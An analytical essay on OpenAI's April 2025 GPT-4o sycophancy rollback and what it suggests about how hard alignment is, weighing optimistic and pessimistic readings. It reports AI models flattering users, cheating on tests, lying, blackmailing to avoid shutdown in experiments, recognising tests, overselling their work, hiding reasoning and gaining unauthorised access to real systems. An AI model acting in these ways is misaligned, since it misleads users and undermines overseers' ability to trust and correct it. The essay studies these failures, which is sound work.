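When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and the other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users were upset, and some told OpenAI that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Surge AI, which evaluates models, reported complaints that GPT-4o had been personable and engaging while GPT-5 was "stiff and robotic". OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back as an option.

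People had other reasons to be annoyed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, listed several in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, including strict temporary usage limits and a fault in the system that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer. Some users may have liked GPT-4o's style without wanting it to flatter them. The backlash shows that some users strongly valued GPT-4o, but it doesn't show what proportion of users they were or how much of the attraction was sycophancy.

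OpenAI had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT warmer again. In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could again act like a friend to users who wanted that. Users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* attributes the warmer tone to users who missed GPT-4o.

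Turley declared his "Code Orange" the same month. He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four people with access to the company's Slack. The message and its target for user growth show that the pressure behind the April launch remained, but not that OpenAI loosened its safeguards to reach the target. Only days or weeks earlier, the company had updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress.

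OpenAI was offering a friendlier ChatGPT, but later that October it also made the Model Spec stricter about how a friendly chatbot should behave. It extended its guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, with examples of how to acknowledge someone's feelings without reinforcing a false belief. A new section discouraged replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

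On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time with two weeks' notice. It removed the model on 13 February, along with several others, including the original GPT-5. It did not change the API at that time, so developers could still use GPT-4o.

OpenAI kept adjusting the tone of its newer models. In January it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and less than three weeks later it made its replies "more measured and grounded". In March it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Almost a year earlier, the staff who tested HH had similarly complained that it was too eager to keep the conversation going.

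## The optimistic reading

OpenAI itself drew an optimistic lesson from the episode. "Our evals won't catch everything," it wrote in its second post, and it expected its tests for subtle problems, such as a change in tone, to sometimes lag behind what it learned in practice. But it also wrote that "real-world use helps us spot problems", and it promised to keep fixing them quickly.

OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and correcting them based on what it learns from real use. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI contrasts this with its handling of GPT-2, an early language model it initially withheld for fear of misuse. Withholding makes sense if a dangerous system could arrive in one sudden jump. OpenAI now expects continuous progress, in which each system is similar enough to the next that developers can learn from it.

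The optimistic case has five premises and a conclusion. They come from different people, not all of whom were writing about GPT-4o.

1. Real use exposed the fault within days. OpenAI wrote that by the Sunday after the release it was clear the model was not behaving as expected.
2. Engineers could work out what had gone wrong. OpenAI named a probable cause within a week, and Lambert called the episode a "simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error".
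3. The company could undo the change quickly. By OpenAI's account the full rollback took about 24 hours, and Lambert put the whole episode at three and a half days.
4. The company's reputation gave it a reason to act. Willison comes closest to making this point. He called the fault "a big story", had already heard from several journalists, and found it more notable that OpenAI had published an explanation at all than what was in it.
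5. Later models did better on tests. OpenAI reported this for sycophancy in GPT-5, and Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, has reported it for alignment more broadly.
6. Therefore, developers who release systems in steps can correct faults like this one. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, holds a general version of this view. He is quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* as writing that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK".

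Hardly anyone disputes the first and third premises. The second is shakier, because OpenAI hedged its diagnosis and published no experiment to confirm it. The rollback did not depend on the diagnosis, since engineers can restore an old model without knowing what is wrong with the new one. But they need to know the cause to keep the fault out of the next model.

The fourth premise holds only when the public complains about the right thing. In April 2025 people complained about flattery, and in August many complained about losing GPT-4o, the more flattering model. Concern for its reputation pushed OpenAI to act both times, but in opposite directions. In a thread that Newgas started on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said OpenAI could conclude from August either that sycophancy is frightening and worth great pains to avoid, or that a model's popularity depends on it.

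Lambert is the closest to a full optimist among those who wrote about the incident itself. He thought OpenAI had responded very well. He also credited the company with publishing a Model Spec that ruled out sycophancy, which let outsiders see that the flattery was a mistake by its own standard. He found it "impressive that things like this don't happen more often", given how little developers know about their models when they release them. But he also wrote that RLHF "will never fully be solved". He expects more faults, and his optimism is about repairing each one as it appears.

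DeepLearning.AI drew much the same lesson in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which describes alignment as an iterative process that is still evolving.

### Whether developers can train the fault away

A rollback shows only that a company kept its old model. The optimistic case also needs evidence that developers can train a better one, and Leike's January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* offers some. The essay does not mention the GPT-4o rollback, so applying its argument to that case is an inference.

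Leike was nervous in early 2025 because developers were using much more reinforcement learning than before, and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being shut down. He wrote a memo about it inside Anthropic, but a year later he judged that it had not aged well.

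He changed his mind mostly because of automated auditing, which uses three models. An auditor model gets a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. A third model then scores the transcript. Leike called the method very imperfect but the best overall measure available.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 in November was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. A model might do well on an audit because it recognises that it is being tested, and Anthropic had seen early signs of this. When the company removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 especially likely to recognise tests, the model became less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike's best guess was that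 test awareness explained only a small part of the improvement.

Leike thought the most important lesson was that "simple interventions are very effective". His colleagues added some example responses, reinforcement learning prompts and artificial data for the reward model to stop models from doing things like blackmail when they worked as agents. The behaviour fell to essentially zero in their tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

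If sycophancy responds in the same way, a modest amount of well-chosen training could have removed HH's fault. GPT-5's results are consistent with this. OpenAI trained it against sycophancy, and its sycophancy score fell to about a third of GPT-4o's.

Later experiments tested the idea on sycophancy directly. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an automated agent that, with little human help, fine-tunes a model to remove a given safety failure. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training).

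In August 2026 Anthropic went further and had Claude work on ten kinds of failure, one at a time. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, tested the result and tried again. Anthropic measured success as the share of the "safety gap" that Claude closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Across the ten failures, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Raising a model's score from 60 to 90 out of 100, for example, would close 75% of the gap. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For sycophancy, nearly all of Claude's proposals used one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. To get cleaner examples, Claude adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic while the model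 wrote them.

Anthropic then gave an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training, to a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The method needed just over 2,000 training examples.

These results are good evidence that developers can readily reduce sycophancy once they can measure it and choose to do so. They are weaker evidence that it will stay low. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and OpenAI attributed the April failure to later training changes that weakened an existing check on sycophancy. Anthropic also acknowledged that some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test for them.

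The audits have also missed serious problems. Later in 2026, Anthropic investigated security incidents involving its models and wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This is consistent with the progress Leike described, because a model can improve on everything an audit covers and still fail elsewhere. But a better audit score is weaker evidence than it appeared to be in January.

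### The view that it was only a product fault

Some people described the episode in terms that have little to do with alignment. Willison called it "the sycophancy bug", and OpenAI filed its second explanation under "Product". On this view, a company shipped a bad update to a popular app, users hated it, and the company restored the old version, as software companies often do. People don't usually treat such rollbacks as evidence about humanity's future.

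This reading has some merit, because people want different things from a chatbot, and OpenAI pointed out that one default personality cannot suit 500 million people. Lambert wondered whether the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes and useless only for personal reflection and debate. If so, OpenAI made a poor trade-off between groups of users, as a company might when redesigning a menu.

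But few users who want a warmer chatbot also want it to congratulate them on stopping their medication, so the replies that worried people were not a matter of taste. Georgetown Law describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, and says a model may exploit quirks in the people who judge it instead of giving better answers. That is an alignment problem by any ordinary definition. Adler told Fortune that the Model Spec, which ruled out sycophancy, was "the core of their alignment approach". Even in the post it filed under "Product", OpenAI concluded that it should treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, as it does with other safety risks.

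The product view also supports the optimists less than it seems to. If the flattery had nothing to do with alignment, the launch is not evidence that alignment is hard, but the quick rollback is not evidence that it is easy either. Anyone who counts the rollback as a success for iterative deployment has to accept that it corrected an alignment failure.

### What made the fault easy to catch

Several things helped OpenAI in April 2025 that a developer could not always count on.

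| What helped in April 2025 | Would it help with subtler flattery? | Would it help with a system that surpasses its raters? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could see the fault | No | Only where there is some other way to check the answer |
| Millions of people were using the model independently | Only if someone collects and grades their conversations | Not if they all lack the same knowledge |
| The model did not hide its behaviour | Probably | Researchers disagree |
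| People could recover from most of the harm | Less so, because the bad advice goes on for longer | Depends on what people allow the system to do |
| OpenAI had an older version to restore | Yes, though it may have the same fault | Yes, while the developer still controls the system |

How quickly OpenAI replaced a flattering model depended mostly on how obvious the flattery was. HH and the version that replaced it can be compared because both flattered people and ran on the same service with much the same users. OpenAI withdrew HH within a week, but kept the milder version as the default for about 100 days and then replaced it as part of a planned launch.

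Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, had predicted something like this during the backlash. Like Romero, he thought people objected because the flattery was too obvious. He wrote that, to jaded engineers who knew AI well, the new GPT-4o was "coming on too strong and breaking the illusion". He expected that companies would still have incentives to make sycophantic models. If he is right, public complaints are a good way to detect clumsy flattery, but they will become less frequent as models flatter more skilfully.

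Having many users makes up for some of this, but only when individual users can recognise the fault on their own. If one user in a million had posted a screenshot of HH, that would have been 500 screenshots a week. Now suppose an update makes a model agree with users' mistakes 12% of the time instead of 10%. Someone who made 50 mistakes in conversation with it would see about six agreeable replies instead of five, and neither they nor any other user would have reason to suspect anything. But a company that graded 100,000 replies to users' mistakes from each version would count about 12,000 agreeable ones against 10,000, and chance would rarely shift that difference by more than about 300. So developers can catch subtle flattery if they have a test for it, which OpenAI did not have in April 2025 but has now.

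The test works only if the grader can tell that the user is mistaken, and raters may not be able to tell when a system surpasses them. Leike wrote that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because people can understand what today's models produce. Developers rely on that understanding to write training data, check transcripts and measure progress. Once they can no longer follow what a model is doing, he expects the work to resemble trying to raise their score on a test that they cannot inspect and have reason to doubt. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said it was unsolved.

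Other researchers told Transformer much the same. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said that methods for using weaker models to help supervise stronger ones had worked better than he expected, but that once models are "qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down".

Leike answers that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. That model can then work on aligning a superintelligence, and people can check its work because alignment research is their own field. The plan is weakest for research that depends on judgment and has no clear right answer. Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 trying to supervise models on hard tasks of this kind and made little progress. He thinks there are ways around this, such as having models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting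 results.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, is more hopeful about supervision but less hopeful about this plan. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he argued that models had arguably already passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep them safe, yet their alignment was still improving. If so, some of the difficulty Leike expects has already arrived without stopping progress. Barak called this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far. It depends on models not scheming or colluding much, because that lets developers use one model to monitor another. But he did not think current models were aligned enough to take over the research, and he thought alignment was improving too slowly to match the rising stakes. He does not discuss the rollback either.

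Optimists differ most from their critics on whether future models will hide their faults. GPT-4o flattered people openly, and Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, expects models to remain fairly open. He argues that the written reasoning of current models is mostly honest, that they cannot yet hide a plot in it unless someone trains them to, and that nobody has seen them plotting to take over. He thinks the most serious objection is that the models are not yet capable enough to try, and replies that they would have no reason to start suddenly.

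However, a model's harmful behavior can go unnoticed even when the model is not trying to hide it. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model encouraged harm only in the susceptible 2% of simulated users. Nothing suggests that it was trying to hide anything, but most users would have had nothing to report.

The last two conditions concern what happens after someone notices. Most people whom HH flattered could close the app and think again, although someone who had stopped taking medication might not recover so easily. In the passage where OpenAI defended learning from real use, it also wrote that it tests extensively before launch for known "frontier risks", which include cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its argument for iteration therefore covers faults that do tolerable harm before people discover them through use.

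Restoring an older version should remain possible as long as the developer controls the model. It would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people would keep their copies. A fault also becomes harder to undo once the faulty model has helped to train its successors. OpenAI's goblins spread this way, through examples the company used to train a later model.

### Users caught what OpenAI had approved

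The strongest objection to all this is that OpenAI's own process failed to stop HH's release, and people on X and Reddit had to raise the alarm. Goedecke pointed out that developers on X are not typical users, and thought it at least plausible that the average user loved the validation. The A/B test results support this. A noisy minority may therefore have led OpenAI to withdraw a bad model that most of its users preferred, and the next fault may not annoy the people who post screenshots.

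An optimist can reply that discovering faults after release is part of the method. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers must combine tests before release with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. Outside critics are part of that monitoring, and they need to find each kind of fault only once, because the company can then test for it. Users noticed the flattery in April, OpenAI built a test for it, and by August it was reporting the results. If developers build a test after every failure, they will depend less and less on users happening to complain.

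This reply works for known faults, but HH had already been released in steps. The A/B test gave the model to a small number of real users first, as iterative deployment recommends, and the result made OpenAI more confident. A smaller or slower release would not have helped unless the company had read what the model was writing to users, instead of measuring how much they liked it.

By 2026 OpenAI was describing a more careful version of the method, with limited access, monitoring of the model's behaviour and new tests before wider release. That version is easier to defend than what the company did in April 2025, when an update it expected to be fairly subtle reached everyone within two days. The opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised after the rollback could also have helped, because volunteers who criticise an unfinished model are probably a lot like the people who complained about HH.

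## The pessimistic reading

People who are little reassured by the rollback give four reasons, often without distinguishing them. They argue that OpenAI was careless, that a problem it had already dealt with returned, that the flattery outlasted attempts to remove it, and that a more capable model would flatter people without their noticing. Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. The more carelessness explains the launch, the less we can learn from it about the limits of training.

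### Carelessness

Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's decision to launch showed that its process was close to a five-alarm fire. Georgetown Law's brief shows that researchers had documented sycophancy well before 2025, and the Model Spec prohibited it. OpenAI still had no test for it and overruled the staff who sensed that something was wrong. Willison thought the "biggest miss" was trusting automated tests and A/B results over those people's judgment.

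Mowshowitz also thought the remedy was too narrow, because a sycophancy test covers only sycophancy and OpenAI was still testing for faults one at a time. He wanted the company to anticipate other likely faults and write tests for them before users ran into them, starting with everything in the Model Spec. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked for much the same. Mowshowitz would also have let hands-on testers veto a launch. He argued that if they think a model seems off and nobody can explain why, the company doesn't understand the model well enough to launch it.

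His objection to user ratings went beyond flattery. He expected them to mislead a company wherever the best result for a typical user differs from the best result on average. Suppose an update benefits 99 people by one point each and harms one person by 200 points. Ratings would favour the update 99 to 1, but it would leave people about one point worse off on average.

The best reply is that carelessness is easy to correct. OpenAI had a sycophancy test by August, and writing it required no scientific advance. Willison compared the company's second post to a good report on a service outage, and software companies have long used such reports to make their products more reliable.

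If the reply is right, the competence argument helps the optimists. John Pressman, another commentator, pointed out at the time that it would be bad news if OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and still released the model. If the company had simply been foolish, the release would be much weaker evidence about alignment. Pressman thought outsiders had too little information to tell which was true, and he considered that a bigger problem, for the moment, than the flattery. Later accounts of the launch mostly suggest that the company was foolish.

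Mowshowitz answered this in 2026, after more serious incidents at OpenAI. He argued that companies will always make stupid mistakes, so an alignment method that works only when nobody makes them is not good enough. After each failure, people say the company could just have avoided the stupid part, and then the next failure has a different one. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that outsiders assume the reasoning about alignment is hard and setting up an enormous number of training tasks correctly is easy, when it is closer to the opposite, and that "even easy common sense alignment is hard".

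On this view, the difficulty of alignment includes the difficulty of doing it competently. That is reasonable as long as nobody counts the same mistake both as proof that OpenAI was sloppy and as proof that even careful people fail at the task.

How hard it is to correct carelessness also depends on what has to change. A sycophancy test takes few resources, but OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it introduced for its most capable models in the summer of 2026 used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Current and former employees told Wired that year that competitive pressure had made it hard to give safety enough priority. If so, OpenAI had added the missing test without removing the pressure to launch.

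### Earlier fixes that come undone

OpenAI said its primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy until the April changes weakened that signal. The company had therefore accidentally lost a partial fix. Mowshowitz concluded more generally that adding or adjusting reward signals can upset a balance and undo earlier repairs, so problems in a model do not stay solved. Jessica Hullman likewise took the episode as a sign that aligning a model after its initial training is a delicate game of heuristics.

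This could happen to a careful company too, because improving a model means changing what training rewards. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually leave repaired code alone while working on something else, but the same weights produce a language model's jokes, medical advice and willingness to disagree, so training aimed at one can alter the others. OLMo 3, for example, became more sycophantic during a stage of training whose examples, if anything, discouraged agreement with falsehoods.

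Software engineers routinely keep a test for every fault they have fixed and rerun all the tests whenever the program changes, to catch fixes that stop working. This is called regression testing, and AI developers can do the same. The sensitivity that makes a fix easy to lose may also make it easy to restore. In the worked example, lowering the weight on user ratings again would reduce flattery.

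The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol partly reversed an earlier improvement in conversations about self-harm, as Mowshowitz would expect. A regression test caught the problem, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Such tests can detect a problem that has returned, but developers still have to decide whether it matters.

Regression tests also cover only the faults someone thought to test for, which is why OpenAI did not notice in April 2025 that its fix had stopped working. Much of a model's good behaviour may likewise depend by accident on a balance of rewards nobody has studied, and the company will learn about some of these accidental fixes only when they fail.

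The incident supports this argument more directly than the other three, because OpenAI's own diagnosis essentially describes the same problem. But OpenAI hedged that diagnosis, and it supports only the fairly modest conclusion that keeping a model aligned takes continual work, much as keeping a large program secure does. This falls well short of showing that the work must fail.

### Flattery that outlasted the repairs

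In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the sycophancy persisted despite OpenAI's attempts to fix it. OpenAI changed the system prompt, promised to refine its training, and then released new models, but ChatGPT was still flattering people in mid-August 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite an essay by Kaj Sotala, who found that in July it was still easy to get chatbots to encourage delusional thinking. They write that companies had been getting harsh press coverage for months, and that the companies' "sustained efforts to fix the behavior" were insufficient.

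They conclude that developers can suppress the symptom but not its source, which they take to be a loose connection between what developers train for and what the model ends up driven to do. Their claim that ChatGPT knew better is part of the same argument. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a trustworthy AI research group at Stanford, made a much milder version of the point to Goldman, saying that targeted changes might bring small improvements but that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

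The phrase "sustained efforts" suggests more work than OpenAI's release notes record. They list no change to the personality of the restored GPT-4o that summer, so flattery in June and July shows mainly that this version was sycophantic, rather than that OpenAI kept retraining it and failing. The last example dates from just after OpenAI had replaced that version with GPT-5, which did much better on the company's sycophancy test.

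Some of the sycophancy that persisted later was also OpenAI's choice. After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer. A company that wants its model to be both friendly and honest may accept more flattery than its training methods make unavoidable.

#### Whether persistence or repair could count against them

Yudkowsky and Soares expected companies to find ways of reducing the problem, given more time, and wrote that they "would not be surprised to see the issue mostly solved eventually". After that, they expected other strange behaviours to keep appearing and developers to suppress them one by one.

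The pessimistic view is hard to test with sycophancy scores. If the flattery continues, pessimists can say its source is still there, and if it fades, they can say a patch has hidden it. People who regard sycophancy as an ordinary engineering fault also expect it to linger for a while and then decline as developers work on it. Because both sides expect much the same scores, the scores can't be used to decide who is right.

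That does not make the view wrong or empty. A doctor can correctly say that a painkiller will relieve a headache without treating its cause. But neither the headache nor its relief is evidence for the doctor's diagnosis, because many conditions cause headaches that a painkiller would relieve, so the doctor needs a different test. Yudkowsky and Soares deserve a little credit for forecasting in August 2025 that the sycophancy would recede, though the optimists forecast it too.

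The two views do differ on some things that researchers can check well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

| What to check | If patches only hide the symptom | If it is an ordinary fault | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour outside the setting that developers trained on | Little improvement | Improvement there too | Claude Opus 4.7 improved on other subjects as well as relationship advice, but much else had changed between the models |
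| Related faults | New ones keep appearing | They become rarer overall | Two months after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's new tests found that it handled delusions and emotional reliance badly |
| Sycophancy after long training on other tasks | It returns | It stays low, with routine checks | Anthropic did not test this in its 2026 experiments |

The Claude result weakly supports the optimists, and the GPT-5 result weakly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. OpenAI might have found those weaknesses in GPT-5 simply because it had started looking for them. The missing experiment, which would be more informative than either result, is for a developer to reduce sycophancy in a model, train it extensively on programming or mathematics, and then measure sycophancy again.

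One part of the argument is hard to test even this way. Yudkowsky and Soares say the game of whack-a-mole lasts only until models are smart enough to fake the behaviour engineers are looking for. After that, good results would no longer be reassuring. They may be right, but anyone who makes this argument needs separate evidence of faking, or every success becomes a reason for suspicion. Such evidence can be collected. Anthropic looked for it in an experiment with Opus 4.5, and the model behaved better, not worse, when it was less able to recognise tests.

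### Flattery that nobody notices

Adler told Goldman that a developer who trains a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Graders can penalise only the flattery they recognise. If they catch crude praise but miss subtle praise, training will reduce the crude kind and may keep rewarding the subtle kind. A model that flattered more subtly than HH could earn the same ratings and return visits without users posting screenshots that alert others to the problem.

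Mowshowitz gave a more general reason to expect trouble as models improve. He was writing about models that cheat on programming tasks, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but flattering a rater exploits a faulty reward in much the same way. Developers train a model on many tasks, some of which have flaws that let it score well without doing what the developer wanted. A more capable model is better at finding these flaws, exploiting them and escaping detection. It also needs harder and more varied tasks to learn from, and these are more difficult to make cheat-proof. Mowshowitz concluded that the chance that training rewards some form of cheating approaches certainty.

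A simple formula shows why. If a model trains on n tasks, and on each one it has an independent chance p of finding a cheat and getting away with it, then:

probability that training rewards at least one cheat = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 10,000, the chance that the model finds at least one cheat is about 10% over 1,000 tasks and 63% over 10,000. If a smarter model is five times as likely to find a cheat on each task, the chance over 10,000 tasks rises to 99%.

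But a model that is rewarded for cheating on one task in 10,000 need not learn to cheat generally, because its honest solutions to the other 9,999 also shape it. The effect depends on how often training rewards the bad behaviour and how far the model generalises from it. In the experiments described earlier, the model that Denison and colleagues trained on a series of cheatable tasks very rarely tampered with its own reward, but the one that Williams and colleagues trained learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few users who rewarded it. Rare flaws in the reward can therefore matter, especially when the model can detect where they are.

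The formula also assumes that the developer's defences stay the same while the model improves. But developers can use better models to look for flaws in the tasks and to grade the answers, so p could fall as well as rise. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic could have avoided the cheating in o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example by letting the model say that it didn't know the answer, or by holding back some tests as a check. He claims, however, that avoiding such cheating will get steadily harder.

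Evidence from recent models is mixed. Jan Leike's audits at Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 was better aligned than earlier, less capable models, the opposite of what the argument would suggest. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, overselling their work in daily use and sometimes making up nonsensical excuses for stopping before a task was finished. It was hard to tell whether the models believed the excuses.

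Overselling is closely related to sycophancy, since a user who has delegated a long task wants to hear that it went well. It is harder to spot than praise for a cereal cafe because the user has to check the work. The evidence of overselling is mostly one researcher's impressions and not a measurement, but the model had done very well on Anthropic's audits, which suggests that those audits miss some pleasing falsehoods.

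The April incident adds little to this argument. It showed that users reward flattery and that a leading company would launch a model based on their ratings, and the argument depends on both premises. But it did not show a model flattering people too subtly for them to notice. That claim is an extrapolation, and it would be nearly as strong or as weak if OpenAI had never released HH.

### A list of warning shots

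In July 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong whom commenters call Fiora published *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*. Fiora listed three "warning shots", failures that should alert people to worse ones, and put GPT-4o first. Fiora blamed the model's sycophancy on training with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and added that even after the rollback it seemed to drive more delusions, suicides and unhealthy devotion than any other model.

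The next item was o3, whose written reasoning was full of phrases that made no sense to readers. Fiora suspected that OpenAI had punished the model for reasoning openly about cheating and so taught it to disguise its thoughts. The last item was OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face that same month.

Fiora thought the common cause was that OpenAI keeps applying pressure until a model's surface behaviour looks right and ignores the reasons the model acquires for behaving that way. Fiora contrasted this with Anthropic, which explains to Claude the reasons for its rules and tries to give it values of its own. Fiora thought this difference was probably related to why Anthropic had produced no comparable warning shots.

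Fiora retracted that contrast in a later edit, calling the belief that Claude was better in this respect "my failed prediction" and telling readers to discount the rest of the essay accordingly. Fiora gave no reason in the edit, but Anthropic's disclosures are a likely one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Chan (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the company had found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs.

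One commenter agreed that the sycophancy and the breach were extremely serious but thought o3 did not belong with them. The commenter argued that OpenAI was unlikely to have heavily punished o3's reasoning in training, because people there already understood the danger of doing so. In one published comparison, o3's reasoning was more useful for catching misbehaviour than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, even though Claude's is much easier to read. A researcher at Apollo who had seen o3's reasoning at various stages of training thought a round of supervised fine-tuning was the most likely cause of its strange phrases.

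Another commenter suspected that Anthropic's faults were just harder to spot. The commenter recalled that models from both companies cheated at high rates in security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, with OpenAI's perhaps one and a half to two times as bad.

Another commenter partly excused OpenAI because it had been in the lead longest, and so met new problems first, and because it had the most users and press attention. The commenter considered Meta's Llama 4 Maverick more sycophantic than any version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had deployed, but hardly anybody used Maverick, so there was no scandal. If two models have the same rare fault and one has a hundred times as many users, that model will produce about a hundred times as many incidents. Counting scandals therefore exaggerates how much worse OpenAI is than its competitors.

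These objections and Fiora's retraction weaken the essay as a criticism of OpenAI, but they do not weaken pessimism about alignment and may strengthen it. If several companies with different cultures and written principles all produce models that flatter users or cheat on tests, the methods they share explain more of the problem and one company's carelessness explains less. However, the companies also share a market, and they may all be moving too fast.

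Fiora proposed giving models good values early and then encouraging them to protect those values during later training. One commenter thought this very dangerous, because a model that had picked up bad values would learn to protect and hide those instead. Developers would then see fewer warning shots, which the commenter wanted to keep seeing. Another, only partly joking, hoped nobody would tell OpenAI, since more visible failures would be extremely useful before models become capable of taking over.

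## How far one incident should move an estimate

Optimists and pessimists both use the April update as evidence, but an event can fit a theory well and still be poor evidence for it. You would expect a company to ship a flattering model sooner or later if alignment is hard, but also if alignment is easy and the company was careless. How far the update should move an estimate depends on how much more you would expect it in one case than in the other.

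Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. To update a belief, you multiply its odds by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before

Suppose the ratio is 3. Someone who thought a hypothesis 50% likely should move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Someone who started at 10% should move to 25%. They still disagree about the hypothesis, though they agree on how strong the evidence was. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) gives a scale for such ratios, adapted from Harold Jeffreys. A ratio between 1 and 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", one between 3.2 and 10 is substantial, and only one above 100 is decisive.

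Here, alignment counts as hard if current kinds of training will not reliably produce the intended behaviour in systems that surpass the people judging them, and easy if they will, given ordinary care. Most people's views are more complicated than either, but two hypotheses are enough to show how the arithmetic works. We can test them against four observations from the April incident: OpenAI shipped the update, people noticed the fault within days, some sycophancy persisted, and later models scored better.

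### That OpenAI shipped the update

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a careless developer would ship a fault like HH's with probability 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.8 if it is easy. These are close because a developer that barely checks is likely to ship the fault either way. A careful developer would ship it with probability 0.5 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. Before hearing about the launch, you think there is an 80% chance that the developer is careless.

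probability of the launch if alignment is hard = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

probability of the launch if alignment is easy = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66

likelihood ratio = 0.82 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.24

Someone who thought it 50% likely that alignment is hard should now think it 55% likely, which is close to the smallest change people can feel. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Good (1979) recalls that Turing's wartime codebreakers measured evidence in decibans, and puts the smallest change that human intuition can detect at about a deciban or half a deciban. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The blog post *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* points out that this limit came from the codebreakers' experience, not from an experiment.

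The result depends heavily on how careless you think the developer is.

| Chance that the developer is careless | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief that alignment is hard becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.56 | 61% |
| 80% | 1.24 | 55% |
| 95% | 1.15 | 53% |
| 100% | 1.125 | 53% |

Even a 50% chance that the developer was careless removes most of the force of the evidence. If alignment is easy, careful developers rarely ship such a fault, so nearly all the launches with the fault come from careless ones. With the original 80% chance of carelessness, the careless share of those launches is 0.64 ÷ 0.66, or 97%. The overall likelihood ratio is therefore a weighted average, with 97% of the weight on the ratio for careless developers (1.125) and 3% on the ratio for careful ones (5).

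Evidence of a lax process therefore weakens the technical lesson. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and overruled its uneasy testers, which puts it near the bottom of the table. The ratio depends on the numbers assumed. Someone who thinks a careless developer would ship such a fault only half the time if alignment is easy gets 0.82 ÷ 0.42, or nearly 2. That ratio would move a 50% belief to 66%, but it is still in Jeffreys's lowest category.

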